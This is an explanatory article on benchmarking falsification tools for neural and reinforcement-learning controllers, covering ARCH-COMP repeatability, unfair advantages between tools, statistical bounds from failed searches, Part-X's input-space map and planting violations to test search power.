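Someone has to run a tool again to confirm how many simulations it needed or how often it failed, because replaying its successful inputs doesn't show either. *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) describes the competition's system for rerunning tools. Developers upload their tool with a Dockerfile, a file that lists the software it needs. The system runs the tool on a common server in a container, an isolated environment built from the Dockerfile, and then archives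 the code and results.

Eleven entries went through this process in 2026, but none came from the falsification category, so that year's falsification rates and simulation counts come from the developers' own runs. Four of the eleven were verification tools for neural network control systems, so neural controllers don't explain the absence of falsification entries. One of those four, CORA, is written in MATLAB, so using MATLAB doesn't rule a tool out either.

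A Dockerfile that specifies the latest version of a library may build a container with different software a year later. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) rebuilt 5,298 images from GitHub projects and compared them with the originals. Archiving the built container along with the Dockerfile avoids much of this risk.

Two searches running side by side on the same server can slow each other down, so their running times may not be comparable. To prevent this, *Reliable Benchmarking* (Wendler, 2026) recommends limiting each tool's time and memory, assigning processor cores deliberately and isolating the runs from one another.

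### How one tool gets more help than another

A counterexample can be genuine even if the tool that found it had an advantage. Five kinds of unequal treatment recur in this literature.

| Difference | How a reader can detect it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Score written by hand | The set-up describes a separate score for each requirement | Repeat the runs with the automatic score alone |
| Settings found by trial and error | Settings change between requirements | Fix the settings, then test on new controllers |
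| Access to the network's activations | The tool needs the weights or internal signals | Repeat the search using only inputs and outputs |
| Different simulator versions | The paper lists several versions or none | Run everything in one version |
| Copied results | Two tables or two years have identical means and medians | Rerun the tool under the rule in question |

ATheNA is the clearest case of a hand-written score. It minimises a weighted average, w × automatic score + (1 − w) × manual score. The automatic score is based on STL robustness, and the manual score on the developers' study of the model. For two requirements about gear changes, the developers set w to 0, so robustness did not guide the search. One of these requires a car entering first gear to stay in it for 2.5 seconds. Its manual score steered the first three throttle values towards 35%, 0% and 50% and the brake towards its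 maximum, which is close to specifying the violating input by hand.

The help made less difference than one might expect. With free inputs, ATheNA falsified this requirement in five of ten runs and random search in one. With fixed inputs, both succeeded in every run, but ATheNA needed an average of 85.9 simulations and random search 20.5. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (Formica, 2022) reports that ATheNA revealed more failures than baseline tools across a large set of models, with no significant difference in running time. This supports the method as a way for engineers to use what they know, but it is weaker evidence about the search algorithm because the result also depends on the engineer.

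Tuning is less visible. FlexiFal's developers chose some settings by trial and error, and its published simulation counts leave out those trial runs. One such setting is the size of the starting dataset, for which they sought the smallest value that still led to a violation. On seven requirements, the mean and median numbers of simulations are identical, for example 200 for one fuel-control requirement and 450 for one about the five cars. This would happen if every run succeeded at a point fixed by the tuned settings.

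Secret benchmarks prevent this kind of tuning. Holzinger and Ladner describe an experiment with them in another category, for systems with affine dynamics, where the organisers added the specifications just before running the tools. The same safeguard is easy to apply to RL controllers, because the experimenter can train new checkpoints with new random seeds after the developers have fixed their settings.

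### What access to the network adds

*FalsifAI* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) uses the neural network's internal activity to guide the search. It adapts the idea of coverage from software testing, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. The simplest criterion counts the neurons whose output exceeds a threshold at some moment. Others count neurons that stay active for a given time, or whose output rises or falls sharply within an interval. FalsifAI still tries to minimise robustness, but it prioritises inputs that produce new network behaviour.

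The FalsifAI evaluation covered 18 neural controllers on three plants, with six requirements. The researchers don't describe these networks as trained with reinforcement learning, so the networks count only as learned controllers. FalsifAI clearly outperformed the existing baseline tools, but it did not always beat a version designed to cover the input space instead of the network's activity.

The second comparison is more useful because it separates the benefit of looking inside the network from the benefit of spreading out the tests. A black-box tool could use the input-coverage version unchanged. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) list the relationship between a network's structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem, so activating more neurons may not lead to more violations.

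A tool can fairly use activations, since an engineer testing their own controller normally has the weights. But the comparison is misleading if a paper credits the search algorithm with an advantage that came from the extra information. Shi and colleagues note that some other falsification tools also collect intermediate signals from the controller or plant, so a reader should check which signals each tool uses, even when a paper doesn't mention coverage.

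### Versions and copied results

Changing the simulator version usually affects results less than changing the inputs. In 2021, moving from MATLAB 2021a to 2021b changed some robustness values by between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹⁰. Differences this small would reverse a verdict only if the behaviour were almost exactly on the limit. The effect can be larger for plants such as the fuel system, whose equations are hard to solve accurately, because small differences can grow during the simulation.

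The tool zlscheck had a more serious version problem, because its developers had rewritten the competition's models in another programming language with a simpler solver. They replayed every counterexample on the original Simulink model and discarded those that did not reproduce the violation. This check removes false violations, but the tool can still miss real ones, because an input that is safe in the rewritten model might cause a violation in the original.

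Copying a valid result from one input rule to another can mislead. CRLFal ran only with fixed-format inputs, and Khandait and colleagues state that they copied its figures into the free-input table. Its counterexamples still hold, because a fixed-format signal is also a valid free input. But on the first-gear requirement, the free-input table shows CRLFal succeeding in all ten runs, after 40.7 simulations on average, while random search succeeded only once. Under the fixed-format rule that CRLFal used, random search also succeeded in every run, with about half as many simulations.

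The competition report states that FlexiFal's figures are also copies. ForeSee's transmission results are identical in the two tables too, but no note explains why. A comparison of search methods should use the fixed-input table for all three tools.

### Whole tools or a shared harness

There is a good case for comparing complete tools as their developers would use them, because an engineer installs the whole program, including its input generator, default settings and restart rules. Forcing every tool into one format may remove the part that makes it effective. For example, Breach found the steam condenser's violation by generating pulses, and a harness that sets each input segment separately would not have shown that strength. A tool's developers also know how to avoid configuration mistakes that an outsider might make.

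With a shared harness, an experimenter can find out why one tool did better by fixing the simulator, inputs, robustness calculation, stopping rule and budget, and changing only the optimiser. Ψ-TaLiRo's modular design suits this. In 2021 the competition's entrants used four different robustness calculators, and for requirements about gears some tools returned ±1 while others returned plus or minus infinity. An annealing search could behave very differently under these two scoring schemes, even though both give the same verdicts.

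A harness can be unfair too. If an experimenter replaces Breach's Global Nelder–Mead with a library routine of the same name, the result no longer applies to Breach. Some methods, including FalCAuN's, also don't fit a loop in which an optimiser proposes one list of numbers at a time.

Comparing complete tools is the better guide for choosing one, provided an independent person runs them with settings fixed in advance. Claims about optimisers need an experiment in the harness. Most papers on RL controllers make claims about search methods, so they should include at least one such experiment, even if their main comparison uses complete tools.

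### When a search finds nothing

If a run ends without a violation, the controller may be safe, the search may be weak or the budget may be too small. Song and colleagues call a system falsifiable once any algorithm falsifies it. No number of failed searches can prove that a system has no violations, so the 12 RL controllers that none of their methods falsified can't be counted as safe.

Random sampling does support a limited conclusion. If N independent samples include no violation, setting (1 − p)^N to 5% gives an upper limit for the share p of violating inputs:

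p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N.

If 300 samples produce no violations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is 0.99%. If more than about 1% of inputs caused violations, the chance of finding none in 300 samples would be less than 5%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples with no violations.

The limit applies only to the distribution from which the samples came. Drawing every throttle value uniformly is a poor model of how people drive, so a 1% limit on the failure rate for these inputs doesn't imply the same limit for real journeys. Even if a controller faced inputs from the sampled distribution, a true failure rate just below 1% would mean nearly 100 failures in 10,000 uses, which may be too many.

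An adaptive search gives no such limit, because it chooses new inputs based on earlier results. In the earlier one-parameter example, a purely local search gets stuck in 60% of its runs. It could simulate 300 safe inputs in the wrong basin, and the random-sampling formula would then put the share of inputs that violate the requirement below 1%, when the true share is 10%.

If an adaptive search starts with 100 independent random inputs and all are safe, they give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3% on the share of inputs that cause a violation, however the search continues. Repeating the whole search with new seeds measures how often it finds a violation on this controller, but not how many violating inputs exist. A simple precaution is to run a few hundred random simulations after any failed search and report their limit separately.

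### Part-X's map of the input space

Part-X tries to draw a stronger conclusion from an adaptive search. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, designed it to estimate what share of the input space violates the requirement, and where. With the settings used in the 2026 competition report, it works as follows:

1. Simulate 20 inputs spread over the whole space and fit a Gaussian process to their robustness values. Choose 20 more inputs by expected improvement.
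2. Use the model to estimate the lowest and highest plausible robustness in the region.
3. If even the lowest plausible value is positive, classify the region as satisfying the requirement. If even the highest is negative, classify it as violating.
4. Otherwise cut the region in two and repeat the process in each half.
5. Keep sampling the classified regions, and reopen any whose classification no longer fits the data.
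6. Stop after 2,000 simulations, or when every region is classified or too small to cut.

Suppose the lowest predicted robustness in a region is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest plausible value is about 0.8 − 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.41, so Part-X classifies the region as satisfying. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the lowest plausible value would be −0.18, and Part-X would split the region.

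The guarantee depends on the statistical model. Pedrielli and colleagues make three assumptions that random sampling does not need: that robustness is smooth within each of a set of subregions, that the model's parameters are known, and that a model fitted to the first samples passes cross-validation.

The table uses the 2026 results to compare Part-X's 95% bounds on the share of inputs that violate the requirement with the share implied by the competition's random search. None of the systems has an RL controller.

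| Requirement | Part-X's bounds | Part-X's successes (mean simulations) | Share implied by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission, speed limit of 120, fixed inputs | 0 to 0.056% | 10 of 10 (30.5) | Below 0.02% |
| Transmission, stay in second gear, fixed inputs | 0 to 0 | 10 of 10 (66.5) | About 1.3% |
| Five cars, sustained gap, fixed inputs | 0 to 0 | 0 of 10 | Below 0.02% |
| Magnet, standard, free inputs | 48% to 88% | 10 of 10 (15.2) | About 2.6% |

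Part-X found violations of the speed limit in every run, while random search found none in 15,000 simulations. Part-X's bounds are consistent with the random-search limit.

An estimate of zero does not prove safety. For the sustained-gap requirement, Part-X found no violation and estimated the violating share at exactly zero, but ForeSee falsified the requirement in eight of ten runs, and the validator confirmed all eight. The true share is therefore above zero, though probably tiny.

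The bounds for second gear can't be right, because Part-X itself found a violation in every run and random search needed only 74.1 simulations on average. This is probably because gears are discrete. If nearly all the samples have the same robustness, a Gaussian process may predict that value everywhere with little uncertainty.

For the magnet, the error seems to be in the other direction. Random search may have used different free inputs from Part-X, but Part-X's bounds also conflict with its own runs. If 48% of inputs caused violations, about one run in 20,000 would find no violation in 15 random samples, but at least five of Part-X's ten runs found none.

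Khandait and colleagues published these bounds without analysing them in depth. An RL controller's saturated commands may create plateaus and jumps, so Part-X's bounds need checking against independent random samples. Its map may still be useful when the bounds aren't. Part-X can also work from only the inputs that another tool has already simulated, to show which regions a failed search left unexplored.

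### Proving safety, or planting a violation

Formal verification can sometimes prove that a controller is safe. In *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2023) describe tools that compute every state a neural control system can reach. One benchmark has a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. For a small range of starting conditions, the tools must check whether it keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts braking. The network is based on model predictive control rather than RL, but the method doesn't depend on how a network was trained. If such a proof succeeds, a falsification tool that finds no violation has given the right answer.

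For larger networks, an experimenter can instead test the search by planting a violation and seeing whether the tool finds it. For example, the experimenter can override the network to command full acceleration whenever the speed and the gap fall within narrow ranges. This gives control over how rare the failure is, but because the override is sudden, robustness may not fall gradually as the search approaches the failure, which would make it harder to find than many real faults.

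Tightening the requirement preserves more of the original robustness landscape. Suppose 10,000 simulations with random inputs find no violation of a controller's speed limit of 120, and the tenth-highest peak speed is 116.8. Lowering the limit to just under 116.8 would make about 0.1% of inputs violate it. This change reduces robustness by the same amount for every input, so the slopes and plateaus don't move.

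Random search with 300 simulations would find such a planted violation in about 26% of runs. If a tool finds it in 28 of 30 runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate has a lower limit of 78%. At a 78% success rate, three independent runs would all miss an equally difficult violation only about 1% of the time, so three failed runs on the original requirement would be fairly good evidence that no similar violation exists. If the tool misses the planted violation as often as random search does, its failure to find a violation of the original requirement is very weak evidence that none exists.

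The test should include more than one planted violation, and the person running the tool shouldn't know where they are. A search that always starts at the corners of the input space will look excellent if the only fault is at a corner. FalBenchGen, which generated the competition's five synthetic networks, could help vary the violations, because it starts from a chosen STL formula and trains a network on traces selected to fit it. Tests on RL controllers would still need faults planted in a control loop, because those networks aren't part of one.
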